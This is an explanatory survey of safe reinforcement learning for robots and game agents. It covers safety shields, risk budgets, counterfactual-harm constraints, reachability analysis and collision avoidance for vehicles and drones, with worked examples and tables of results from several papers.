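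An agent can also get stuck because of the action that replaces a blocked move. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop. When they placed new obstacles on the agent's usual route, the agent stopped in front of them and stayed there. They then let the agent use its model to simulate what would happen after each safe move. With one step of prediction, it got around the obstacles on routes that averaged about 6% longer than the shortest ones.

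Moving obstacles are much harder to handle in this way. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. A shield that must guarantee safety has to keep the agent out of all 25, which is more than half of each of their test grids.

### Calculating risks just in time

A shield computed in advance covers many situations that the agent will never reach. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) calculate risks only for the agent's next decision. They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each player tries to be the first to eat all its apples without crashing into the other snake or itself.

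A snake can turn only at crossings. When the snake enters a corridor, the shield starts calculating the risk of each possible turn at the next crossing, taking into account everywhere the other snake could be by then. If the other snake chooses a corridor in the meantime, the shield recalculates using that choice.

With horizons of up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest calculation took about three seconds. Computing time grows exponentially with the horizon and has no guaranteed upper limit. The method therefore suits only agents that can wait for an answer, which a factory robot often can but a car in fast traffic usually can't.

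A simple learner won 96 of 100 games with a 15-step shield, compared with 54 without it. This learner used only the distance to the next apple, so it could not learn to avoid the other snake without a shield. A more capable learner would benefit less from the shield.

Könighofer and colleagues also trained neural networks, which received the positions of both snakes. Here, the shields used a fixed limit on risk instead of δ and allowed only the safest move if no move met the limit. In one experiment, the reward encouraged the snake to cut off its opponent, which meant taking risks. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

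| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with 1% limit, plus penalties for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with 50% limit, plus penalties for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

The agents trained with a shield did worse once it was removed. A shield prevents most crashes, so the agent has little chance to learn which moves cause them. Deducting 100 points for every blocked move helped, but these agents still won fewer unshielded games than the agent trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay after training. With it in place, all four agents did about equally well.

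A strict limit can also make an agent lose games. In an experiment with a more cautious snake, a 1% limit led to slightly lower rewards during training than a 50% limit. The snake passed up apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave its opponent time to finish first.

### Small risks that add up

Risk can build up over a whole game even when the risk of each decision is limited. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent faces an unavoidable 10% risk of harm. Before that, it has two chances to take an extra 10% risk. Taking one raises the total risk to 19%, and taking both raises it to 27.1%.

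A shield with δ = 0.5 allows both because, at each decision, half of the 19% risk is less than the unavoidable 10%. The shield fails if the designer wants to keep the total risk below 20%.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and allow every policy that respects the limit, even if the shield keeps track of the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless door and a deadly one, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that uses the deadly door in only one of the rooms respects the limit, whichever room it is. To allow both such policies, a shield must allow the deadly door in both rooms, but then it also allows a policy that uses the deadly door in both and is certain to end in disaster.

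If the agent heads for the deadly door in the left room, its actions so far don't show what it would have done in the right room. Blocking the door interferes with an acceptable policy, but a shield that allows the deadly door in both rooms also allows the disastrous policy.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in situations it did not reach. It allows every acceptable policy but does not guarantee that risk stays within the limit, and in tests it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations. It guarantees the limit, but in tests it allowed no more than a shield that permits only the safest actions. They also build shields that start out strict and allow more as they record what the agent tries to do, as long as the total risk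 stays within the limit. These shields are safe and less restrictive, but may need very large records.

### Plausible odds and a budget of risk

These guarantees hold only if the model's probabilities are correct. A ghost seen turning left three times out of four may turn left 75% of the time, or only half the time. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues replace each estimate with a range of plausible values, which turns the model into a robust MDP. The ranges are wide enough to contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence, and they narrow as samples accumulate.

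The shield also keeps a budget, which is the probability of harm that the agent may still incur. It starts at the designer's limit. Before each move, the agent sets a new budget for every state in which it might end up. The shield allows the move if

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{s'} P(s') \, v(s') \le y$$

Here *y* is the current budget, *v*(*s'*) is the new budget if the agent lands in state *s'*, and 𝒫 is the set of plausible odds for the move. The average new budget must not exceed the current one, even under the least favourable odds in 𝒫. Each new budget must be at least the lowest risk the agent can achieve from that state. If the agent picks randomly between moves, the rule applies to the average over them.

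For example, Pac-Man may have a budget of 5% and be considering a move that has a 10% to 40% chance of taking it close to a ghost. The lowest achievable risk is 15% close to the ghost and 1% otherwise. In the worst case, the move needs a budget of 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 1% = 6.6%, so the shield blocks it.

Suppose further observations narrow the range to between 10% and 20%. The move now needs at most 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 1% = 3.8%, so the shield allows it. Pac-Man can carry over the remaining 1.2 points by setting the new budgets to 16.2% and 2.2%.

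The budget also solves the two-room problem, because the agent has to divide it before the coin toss. It can put 100% on the left room and 0% on the right, or the reverse, but not 100% on both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows stays within the limit, whichever of the plausible odds are true. They also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent using the shield can do almost as well as any policy that is safe under all the plausible odds.

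One test of the shield used a 7-by-10 Pac-Man board with one ghost, which headed for Pac-Man 40% of the time and otherwise moved at random. The limit on the risk of being caught was 5%. In a harder version, 10% of Pac-Man's own moves went wrong, and the limit was 50%. Other tests used a media-streaming buffer and a grid with bombs.

With few samples, the robust shields kept the agent well within the safety limits, but it earned poor rewards. In the harder Pac-Man game, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. As samples increased to as many as 20,000 for each action in each state, the agent's rewards came close to those it earned with a shield that used the exact odds. With a shield based on single estimates, the agent often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when samples were small or moderate.

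Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used only 15 test episodes for each safety measurement and repeated the training only three times. These samples are too small to tell a 5% risk from a 10% one, so the proofs are better evidence than the tests.

The amount of data is a more practical concern. Even without the coins, the Pac-Man model has 4,624 states, so 20,000 samples in each state amount to more than 90 million simulated moves for every type of action. A physical robot could not collect that much data. Samples alone also cannot prove that an event is impossible, no matter how many there are, so the designer has to know which events can happen, or how likely the rarest of them is.

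Brorholt and colleagues collect the data while the agent trains and update the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first, the agent knows so little that almost every action looks unsafe, and a shield that blocked all of them would prevent the agent from learning more. The agent therefore ignores the shield on 5% of its steps and picks an action at random, which helps it explore but leaves it unprotected on those steps.

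One test required an aircraft to keep its distance from another plane that changed altitude at random. The final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, whatever the horizon. An agent needs more data to learn about a moving plane than about a fixed obstacle. Because the agent also has more data on familiar routes, worst-case ranges can make a mediocre familiar route look safer than a better unexplored one.

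Nor do these methods handle a ghost that learns to counter Pac-Man.

### Forbidding past mistakes

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, built a shield that needs no probabilities. When an action in some state leads to a catastrophe, the agent adds that state and action to a table of forbidden pairs. It never repeats a mistake in the table, and several agents can share the same table. In a test with ten agents on a grid where lava sometimes covered the tiles, agents that shared a table learned the best policy about ten times faster than agents that each kept their own.

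Shperberg and colleagues give the example of a dog that jumps in front of a car. The first car may hit it, but the rest of the fleet could learn from the mistake. This works only if exactly the same state occurs again and someone identifies the action that caused the crash, which may have happened many steps earlier.

Chance makes this harder. If a car hit the delivery robot from the first section at a crossing with a 1% risk, the table might forbid that crossing for good, while a more dangerous crossing where the robot had not been hit would stay open.

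## A rover on slippery ground: penalising only the harm a learner could have avoided

Many designers train an agent to be safe by taking points off its reward after every accident. Like a table of forbidden moves, this treats bad luck as a mistake. Suppose a simulated rover starts a training run at full speed one metre from a wall, too close to stop, and loses 500 points for any crash. It loses the same number of points whether it brakes or accelerates, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake.

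In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on violations of a safety rule. The training program usually multiplies the violations by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and raises the weight until the agent stays within the limit. If some violations are unavoidable, the agent may never get within the limit. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) point out in *Do No Harm* that the weight then keeps rising and destabilises learning.

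Designers often avoid this by starting every training run in an easy state, such as standing still in the middle of a corridor. Vaskov and colleagues object that the agent then rarely experiences states close to danger and may act unsafely when it reaches one. In some environments, outside forces will push the agent into danger wherever it starts.

Plain penalties work in some conditions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) cites a proof that a large enough penalty leads to the same behaviour as a strict ban on failure. But *Safe Value Functions* (2021), which examines how large the penalty has to be, considers only starting points from which the agent can avoid failure. When failure is unavoidable, a penalty that grows with the severity of the crash at least gives the agent a reason to brake.

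### Which accidents are avoidable

A vehicle is in a viable state if it can still avoid harm. If it can only brake, it needs enough room to stop. Its stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* is its deceleration. At 10 m/s, a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so it cannot avoid an obstacle that appears 8 m ahead. On ice, where it can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 25 m.

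At 8 m, the vehicle has not hit anything. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states like this, which break no rule now, from states from which a given policy will keep to the rules in future. If the vehicle can steer around the obstacle, its state is viable after all.

One can find the viable states by working backwards from the harmful ones. With full braking at 5 m/s², a vehicle moving at 5 m/s stops in one second, after covering 2.5 m. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s covers 7.5 m while slowing to 5 m/s, so it needs 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 m to stop. At 15 m/s, it covers 12.5 m while slowing to 10 m/s, so it needs 22.5 m.

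The general method, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, gives each state a value:

$$V(s) = \max\{\, h(s),\; \min_{a} \max_{s'} V(s') \,\}$$

Here *h*(*s*) measures the harm in state *s* and is positive only if *s* breaks a safety rule. The rest works as in Schmalz and Jain's calculation for checking learned policies, except that theirs counts every failure as 1. With graded harm, a state is viable if *V*(*s*) is zero or less, and otherwise *V*(*s*) is the severity of the mildest accident the agent can still guarantee. If the vehicle brakes fully from 8 m, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s instead of 10 m/s, with a fifth of the energy.

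Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, use the runaway weight to identify states where the agent cannot stay safe. A single limit on average violations lets an agent be unsafe in some states if it is safe enough in others, so they give each state its own weight. They prove that the weight grows without limit in states that are not viable. It falls to zero well inside the viable region and settles at a finite value on the boundary. After training, the weights therefore give an approximate map of where the agent can still be safe, although someone has to choose how large a weight counts as infinite.

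### Comparing the learner with a default policy

Vaskov and colleagues avoid calculating the viable states. They choose a default policy, such as braking as hard as possible, and count only the harm the learner causes beyond what the default would have caused in the same circumstances.

They adapted this from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), which gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first harms nobody.

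In slightly simplified notation, the harm that a learner with policy π causes from state *s*ₜ is

$$H(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; G_\pi - \max\{0,\, G_\mu\}\}\big]$$

$$G_\pi = \max_{\tau > t} \gamma^{\tau - t} g(s_\tau)$$

The function *g* is positive when the agent breaks a safety rule and increases with the severity of the violation. *G*π is the learner's worst violation from a given state onward, with later violations counting slightly less because γ is just below 1. *G*μ is the worst violation under the default policy μ, starting from the same state and with the same random disturbances. Under the constraint, the largest harm in a run, also discounted by γ, must average zero.

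Suppose *g* is the impact speed, the default is full braking and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If an obstacle appears 8 m ahead of a vehicle moving at 10 m/s, the default hits it at 4.5 m/s. A learner that also brakes fully causes no harm, while one that coasts hits the obstacle at 10 m/s and causes a harm of 5.5. If the obstacle appears at 12 m, the default stops in time, so the coasting learner causes a harm of 10. A learner can always meet the constraint by copying the default, so unavoidable crashes no longer force the weight up.

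Vaskov and colleagues also tested two weaker constraints. One requires the learner to do no worse than the default on average over all starts, so it can crash from easy starts if it does better from hard ones. The other makes the same comparison in every state the learner visits, but it can still allow avoidable harm. If the default crashes only in gusts from the left and the learner only in equally common gusts from the right, their averages match, but the default would have avoided all of the learner's crashes.

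To make the comparison, the training program rewinds the simulator, runs the default for four or five steps with the same disturbances, and estimates the rest. This is possible only because the simulator records the disturbances. Real data don't show what the other action would have done to the same patient or vehicle. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that with such data one has to assume how closely the two outcomes are correlated. Suppose one action scores 1 point more than another on average, and both scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. By their formula, the action with the higher average leaves 36% of individuals worse off if the outcomes are uncorrelated, but only 13% if the correlation is 0.9. Nobody can tell from the data which figure is right, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

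### The rover and the tractor-trailer

In the first test, a simulated rover had to drive through a U-shaped corridor and stop at a goal. The ground's friction coefficient ranged from 0.3, which is slippery, to 1.0, and the rover had only a noisy measurement of it. The default policy was to brake as hard as possible while steering towards the middle of the corridor. This policy would have failed from half of the starting states.

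In the second test, a tractor had to park a trailer without being able to measure its wheelbase, which varied. The default was to brake fully and hold the steering wheel still, which would have failed from 22% of the starts. Violations counted for more at higher speed.

Vaskov and colleagues tested ten constraints, each from 20,000 starts. The table shows five of them. "Kept safe" is the share of starts in which the learner stayed safe, counting only starts in which the default did. "Harm" is the share of runs in which the learner did worse than the default would have done.

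| Constraint used in training | Rover: kept safe | Rover: harm | Tractor-trailer: kept safe | Tractor-trailer: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on probability of violation, easy starts only | 96% | 5% | 94% | 16% |
| No worse than default on average over all starts | 96% | 6% | 80% | 23% |
| No worse than default on average in each state | 97% | 5% | 92% | 14% |
| No counterfactual harm, measured by severity | 96% | 5% | 94% | 11% |
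| No counterfactual harm, measured by probability | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

The harm constraint came out best in both tests, with harm measured by probability for the rover and by severity for the tractor-trailer. Measuring it by severity gave the rover no clear advantage, and measuring it by probability gave the tractor-trailer little. Vaskov and colleagues explain that the tractor avoids all harm only if it brakes at exactly the maximum rate, which a learner that picks its actions partly at random rarely does. The rover can avoid harm more easily by steering towards the middle. A designer with a new task would probably have to try both versions.

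The best agents stayed safe without completing fewer tasks. From starts where the default was safe, the rover reached its goal safely 99% of the time and the tractor-trailer 93%, the highest rate in each test. In the parking task, the agent trained only from easy starts stayed safe as often as the best harm-trained agent, but its violations were more severe.

### The choice of default

The tractor's default policy never swerves. If the default would have crashed, a learner that crashes no harder has done no harm, even if the learner could have steered around the obstacle. Vaskov and colleagues measured how often a learner stayed safe when the default did not, and found rates of 6% to 9% for the tractor-trailer and 1% to 3% for the rover. They attribute the higher rates to the tractor's speed and its weaker default, and say that a default with evasive steering would lower them. They think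 the weak default did not make the harm-trained agent less safe. However, with that default, the constraint gave the agent no reason to look for more ways to avoid such crashes.

A worse default action would excuse more harm. If the default were to do nothing, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s towards an obstacle could hit it at full speed and be counted as causing no harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that doing nothing would probably crash a car on a highway, and *Low impact agency* (2023) makes the same point about a car entering a curve. Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe defaults for continuous control an open problem. Richens and colleagues offer no general method either and leave the choice of default to the practitioner.

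In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue against using default actions to define harm at all. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction, the doctor has taken the default action, so under such a definition there is no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that this case should be compared with no treatment, and that having to state the comparison is an advantage.

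Beckers and colleagues prefer to compare the outcome with a default level of well-being. They describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path, 8 seconds away. Its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but prevented something worse. If it could also have alerted him, and he could have swerved in time as he claims, preventing the collision does not excuse the harm. Their definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had, though it does not settle the dispute.

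Vaskov and colleagues reply that a default policy is more practical for a moving vehicle. To set a default level of well-being, a designer would first have to work out what the vehicle could achieve from each state. For example, a car 8 m from an obstacle could not meet the standard "uninjured" if it could neither stop in time nor steer around the obstacle.

### Getting into exposed situations

An agent penalised only for avoidable harm might stop trying to stay out of dangerous situations. It could drive at 10 m/s towards a blind corner, brake fully when an obstacle appears 8 m ahead, and cause no further harm by the definition.

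Vaskov and colleagues address this by comparing the learner with the default in every state it visits, over an unlimited horizon, because leaving the viable states can take several steps. Had the default taken over 30 m before the corner, it would have stopped after 10 m and never met the obstacle. The learner's crash therefore counts in full as harm from that earlier state.

This works only if the comparison reaches back far enough. The rover's replay covers five half-second steps, and beyond that the program relies on a learned estimate of how the default usually fares. If the estimate misses a rare obstacle, the comparison may miss it too. The comparison also fails if the default is just as exposed as the learner. An underwater vehicle that lingers in a shipping lane causes no harm by this measure if its default is to stay put, because the ship would have hit it anyway. For the collision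 to count as harm, the default would have to be leaving the lane.

Neither experiment included other agents. Vaskov and colleagues name this and their hand-designed defaults as limitations, and plan to study both. The definition also does not assign fault among several drivers, so someone would have to decide who was at fault.

### Emergency steering on a low-grip road

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, charge a car for leaving the viable states, without naming a default. They estimate *V* for a car approaching a stationary obstacle, counting both collisions and loss of stability as harm. The safety cost is

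$$c(s) = \min\{1,\; \max\{0,\; V(s)/\varepsilon\}\}$$

where ε is a positive number that the designer chooses. The cost stays at zero while the car can still avoid harm, rises once it can't, and stops rising at 1.

The estimate of *V* comes from more than 300 avoidance tests by five professional drivers, which yielded about 4.4 million samples. The learning method gives more weight to the safer actions in these data. Whether a harm counts as avoidable therefore depends on what the drivers tried, which makes their driving a kind of hidden default.

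The test road had a friction coefficient of 0.3, on which a car moving at 15 m/s needs about 38 m to stop. The learned policy controlled only the steering. In simulation, the car avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane in every run. A version of the policy whose cost reflected only the present danger also avoided every collision, but it reached the target beyond the obstacle without leaving the road or turning too far in only 70% of runs. The test used only ten random seeds, so this difference is based on a small number of runs.

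Jiang and colleagues then tried the policy in a real car at about 15 m/s, with electronic stability control switched off. Both the policy and a conventional planner and controller avoided the obstacle, but the car's peak rate of rotation was 15.5 degrees per second with the policy, compared with 32.1 with the conventional system. The largest steering angle was 4.96 degrees, compared with 11.25.

This approach penalises a car for entering a hopeless state, even when an outside event put it there. If an obstacle suddenly appears 8 m ahead, the penalty jumps whether or not the car could have expected it. Once the penalty reaches 1, it no longer distinguishes a bad crash from a worse one. The car was never penalised for an outside event in these tests because the obstacle never moved and the car could always get around it. Jiang and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work.

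### When harm is unavoidable

An agent that can't avoid harm can still limit it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train an agent to maximise its reward where it can avoid harm and to minimise the worst harm where it can't. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) sets the same two goals for agents that learn from recorded data. Zhang and colleagues use a learned shield. If some action still looks safe, the shield changes the agent's chosen action as little as possible; otherwise, it steers the agent towards the least harmful action. Unlike the counterfactual constraint, this approach gives the agent a reason to do better than a default.

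In one test, a simulated humanoid robot is pushed near an area that represents a person. After a hard push, the robot stops trying to balance and falls away from the person, protecting its head and hands. It stayed out of the area in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best rival method and 21.5% with no shield. However, it earned 31% less task reward than that rival because it could not walk after falling. In runs where every method failed, it intruded least on average, but its lead over the next best method was much smaller than the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the robot entered the area, but did not estimate how badly it would have injured anyone.

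Another test used a simple vehicle on a line, whose reward drew it out of the safe zone. From 350 of the 4,096 test starts, the vehicle could not avoid leaving the zone. From those starts, ordinary reinforcement learning with a heavy penalty that grew with the violation did as little harm as the new method. The new method's advantage was in the other starts, where it earned the most reward of any method that stayed safe.

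## Drones among moving obstacles: learning to predict and avoid collisions

The obstacle in Jiang and colleagues' driving tests never moved, so the car only had to know where it was. A drone flying among pedestrians or other drones also has to predict where each of them will be a second or two later and decide how much room to leave in case the prediction is wrong. Leaving too little room can cause a collision, while leaving too much makes the drone fly slowly, take long detours or stop.

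### Velocity obstacles

The simplest prediction is that everything will keep moving as it does now. Fiorini and Shiller (1998), in *Motion planning in dynamic environments using velocity obstacles*, built a planning method on this assumption. A velocity obstacle is the set of robot velocities that would eventually cause a collision if the other object kept its present speed and direction. The robot picks a velocity outside this set and recalculates as new measurements arrive. Sailors have used the same geometry since at least 1903.

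Stern and Shiller (2025), in *From NLVO to NAO*, explain how to construct the set. The planner shrinks the robot to a point and enlarges the obstacle by the robot's radius. It then draws a cone from the robot that just encloses the enlarged obstacle. If the robot's velocity relative to the obstacle points into the cone, the two will collide. Shifting the cone by the obstacle's velocity gives the velocities the robot must avoid.

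Suppose a drone is flying east at 4 m/s. A second drone, 20 m further east and 6 m further north, is flying west at the same speed. The two collide if their centres come within 1 m of each other. The second drone is about 17° north of east from the first, and the cone extends less than 3° either side of that line. The first drone's velocity relative to the second points due east, well outside the cone, so the first drone keeps its course and predicts that the other will pass 6 m away.

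One second later, the second drone turns 53° to its left without changing speed. It now moves west at 2.4 m/s and south at 3.2 m/s. The drones are 12 m apart from east to west and 6 m apart from north to south. These distances shrink at 6.4 m/s and 3.2 m/s, so both reach zero after 1.9 seconds, and the drones collide if the first one keeps the velocity that was safe before the turn.

The first drone can still avoid a collision if it recalculates at once. With an acceleration of 6 m/s², it needs about 0.6 seconds to move 1 m sideways, so a sidestep comes too late if the other drone turns half a second before impact.

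The same assumption can also cause false alarms. In Stern and Shiller's example, a car in the inner lane of a curved road may seem to be on a collision course with cars in the outer lane. Their method replaces the straight line with the obstacle's actual curved path and uses accelerations as well as velocities. This requires knowing or predicting the path, which is easier when the obstacle is a car in a lane than when it is a bird. *Dynamic Collision Avoidance Using Velocity Obstacle-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that the original method ignores the robot's limits, so the robot may choose a safe velocity it cannot reach in time.

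### Learning to recognise a coming collision

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter*, trained a drone to estimate collision risk directly from its depth camera, without tracking individual objects. During training, the simulator knows the true position and velocity of every obstacle. From these, it calculates how close each obstacle will come to the drone and when, again assuming constant velocities over a short period. The risk from one obstacle is

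$$\text{risk} = e^{-\alpha t}\left(1 - \frac{d}{r}\right)^2$$

where *t* is the time until the closest approach, *d* is the distance at that moment, *r* is the required safety distance and α sets how quickly the risk fades with time. If *d* is at least *r*, the risk is zero. With α = 1 per second and *r* = 1 m, an obstacle that will hit the drone dead centre in one second has a risk of 0.37. One that will pass half a metre away at the same moment has a risk of 0.09.

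The simulator turns these values into a map of 34 horizontal directions, each with a number for the risk in that direction. The map enters training in three places:

- The drone's neural network has to predict the map from its last 15 depth images, and training corrects its errors directly.
- The part of the network that chooses velocities receives the predicted map as an extra input.
- The reward falls with the highest true risk on the map, as well as with the drone's present closeness to any obstacle it can see.

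An ordinary penalty gives the network a single number after a collision. The map also shows which direction the danger came from. After training, the drone relies on its own predicted map and no longer needs the simulator's information.

Mei and colleagues tested the drone in six simulated corridors, each 30 m long and 10 m wide. Moving obstacles went back and forth in straight lines at 1 to 5 m/s. They compared their system with three earlier ones. FAPP tracks obstacles and optimises a path around them, NavRL combines reinforcement learning with a separate obstacle detector, and P2M learns from a laser scanner that covers all directions. The table shows the share of 20 trials in which the drone reached its goal without a collision.

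| Obstacles in the corridor | FAPP | NavRL | P2M | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fixed, 10 moving | 80% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| 15 fixed, 15 moving | 60% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 20 fixed, 20 moving | 30% | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| 25 fixed, 25 moving | 20% | 15% | 40% | 55% |
| 35 moving | 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 fixed | 70% | 65% | 60% | 70% |

The new drone did best in every corridor with moving obstacles, but it still failed in half of the trials when all 35 obstacles moved. Its lead over P2M is uncertain. It succeeded in 83 of 120 trials over all six corridors, and P2M succeeded in 72. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The lead over FAPP and NavRL is much clearer, although those systems flew under lower speed limits.

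The difference in clearance was more consistent. In the four mixed corridors, the new drone's minimum clearance was between 35 and 43 cm, compared with 14 to 33 cm for P2M. It flew more slowly, at 3.4 to 4.0 m/s against 3.7 to 4.2 m/s, but usually took a shorter path. With 20 fixed and 20 moving obstacles, the two drones would therefore have needed about the same time. With 15 of each, the new drone would have needed about 19% longer. These figures cover only successful flights.

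In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. Without the risk map, success fell from 55% to 40% in the corridor with 25 fixed and 25 moving obstacles, and from 50% to 30% in the one with 35 moving obstacles. In the second corridor, the drone without the map also flew about 5% faster and passed closer to obstacles. Without the component that combines images over time, success fell to 50% in the mixed corridor and to 20% where all obstacles moved. A single depth image shows where a pedestrian is but not which way they are walking. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a difference of 20 points is only four flights.

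Mei and colleagues then flew a real drone in a forest, among stacked boxes and among pedestrians, without further training. When a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle, the drone braked to a hover and then flew around them. These flights show that the method can work outside a simulator, but the team reports no success rate for them.

The risk map has the same main weakness as velocity obstacles, which is that it assumes obstacles move at constant velocity. In the example of the two drones, the risk would have been zero until the second drone turned. The simulated corridors tested this weakness only lightly, since the obstacles flew straight between waypoints. Mei and colleagues list this assumption and the blind spots of a forward-facing camera as limitations, and plan to add learned predictions of obstacle paths.

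### Barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula, usually written *h*, that measures how much margin the robot has left before a collision. It is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The robot may use up some of its margin, but it has to do so more and more slowly as the margin shrinks:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a person, so that *h* is the distance minus 1 m. With *k* = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 4 m/s from 5 m away, at up to 1 m/s from 2 m away, and not at all from 1 m away. If it always moves as fast as the rule permits, *h* halves about every 0.7 seconds and never reaches zero. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot must stop when they are 2 m apart and then back away.

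The constant *k* controls how cautious the robot is. A robot with a top speed of 4 m/s needs 0.9 seconds to go from 5 m to 1.5 m if nothing slows it down. The rule slows the robot so that this takes 1.2 seconds with *k* = 2 and 2.1 seconds with *k* = 1, which gives it more time to react if the person does something unexpected.

This simple version assumes the robot can change its speed instantly. A real drone controls its acceleration, so its barrier also has to account for stopping distance. Otherwise, *h* may still be positive after the drone has left the viable states.

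The most direct use of a barrier is as a filter, or shield, that replaces any action that breaks the barrier's rule with the closest action that satisfies it for every obstacle.

*Distributionally Robust Acceleration Control Barrier Filter for Efficient UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2025) presents such a filter for drones. It runs 100 times a second and enlarges the required distance to allow for, among other things, the delay between sensing and acting and sudden acceleration by the obstacle. If the obstacle can accelerate at 5 m/s² and the filter looks 0.4 seconds ahead, the allowance for acceleration is ½ × 5 × 0.4² = 0.4 m. Looking 0.8 seconds ahead would increase it to 1.6 m. The filter raises its estimate of the obstacle's maximum acceleration whenever it measures a higher one.

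The filter adds a further margin for errors in measuring position and speed. For a collision risk of 10%, this margin is three standard deviations of the predicted distance. For 1%, it is almost ten, because the formula must hold for any distribution of errors. The drone divides its total risk allowance among the obstacles, giving the largest share to those that are close and approaching fast. Oddly, the most urgent obstacle therefore gets the smallest margin for measurement error.

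In 3,000 simulated runs with two obstacles, drones with this filter avoided 99.6% of collisions, about the same as with three other methods, and used 31% to 54% less computing time than they did. A harder test with noisier measurements compared two ways of deciding when to switch the filter on. An early-warning component simulates possible futures for each obstacle and switches the filter on if the worst 5% of them look dangerous. With this component, 82.5% of runs succeeded, compared with only 34.9% for a simpler trigger that checked a single future moment, because the simpler trigger often started the filter too late.

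In the same test, planning a larger sideways clearance did not always help. About 82% of runs succeeded with a clearance of 1 m or 3 m, but 77.6% succeeded with 4 m.

Mandaokar and Rinner also threw objects at a small drone, which avoided them in all 15 flights, including five in which a second drone flew at it as well. In the closest case, the centres were 20.1 cm apart, just above the 20 cm limit. External cameras measured all the positions, so these flights did not test whether a drone could detect the objects itself.

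### Using the barrier to train a robot

A filter can also act during training, but the agent then learns less about danger, as Könighofer and colleagues' shielded snakes did. In *DODGER*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk to a goal among moving obstacles. They instead let the agent carry out its own actions in the simulator and used the barrier only to evaluate them.

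At each step, the training program calculates the action a filter would have produced. The further the agent's own action is from that one, the more reward the agent loses. The program also reduces the agent's positive rewards, including those it expects later, by up to 25%, depending on how badly the action broke the barrier rule. It doesn't reduce penalties, because that would make the penalty for a collision smaller when the agent had also broken the barrier rule.

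The barrier in DODGER depends on how the robot moves relative to the obstacle:

$$h = v_{\text{away}} + \lambda\, v_{\text{side}}^2 + \mu$$

Here *v*away is the speed at which the robot moves away from the obstacle, which is negative if they are approaching each other, and *v*side is their relative sideways velocity. The values λ and μ vary with distance and speed, so the rule is looser for distant or slow obstacles. For example, with λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, a robot approaching at 1 m/s with no sideways motion has an *h* of −0.5, which is unsafe. If it also has a sideways speed of 0.8 m/s, *h* is 0.14, which is safe because the robot is on course to pass the obstacle.

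Park and colleagues compared DODGER with two methods that carried out filtered actions during training. One added up the barrier penalties for all obstacles and the other counted only the most critical obstacle. Training ended when the robot's average success rate over three successive tests reached 95%.

| Training method | Obstacles up to 0.6 m/s | Obstacles up to 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| DODGER | 95% after 114 million steps | 95% after 536 million steps |
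| Filtered actions, most critical obstacle only | 95% after 277 million steps | 88.5% after 1,200 million steps |
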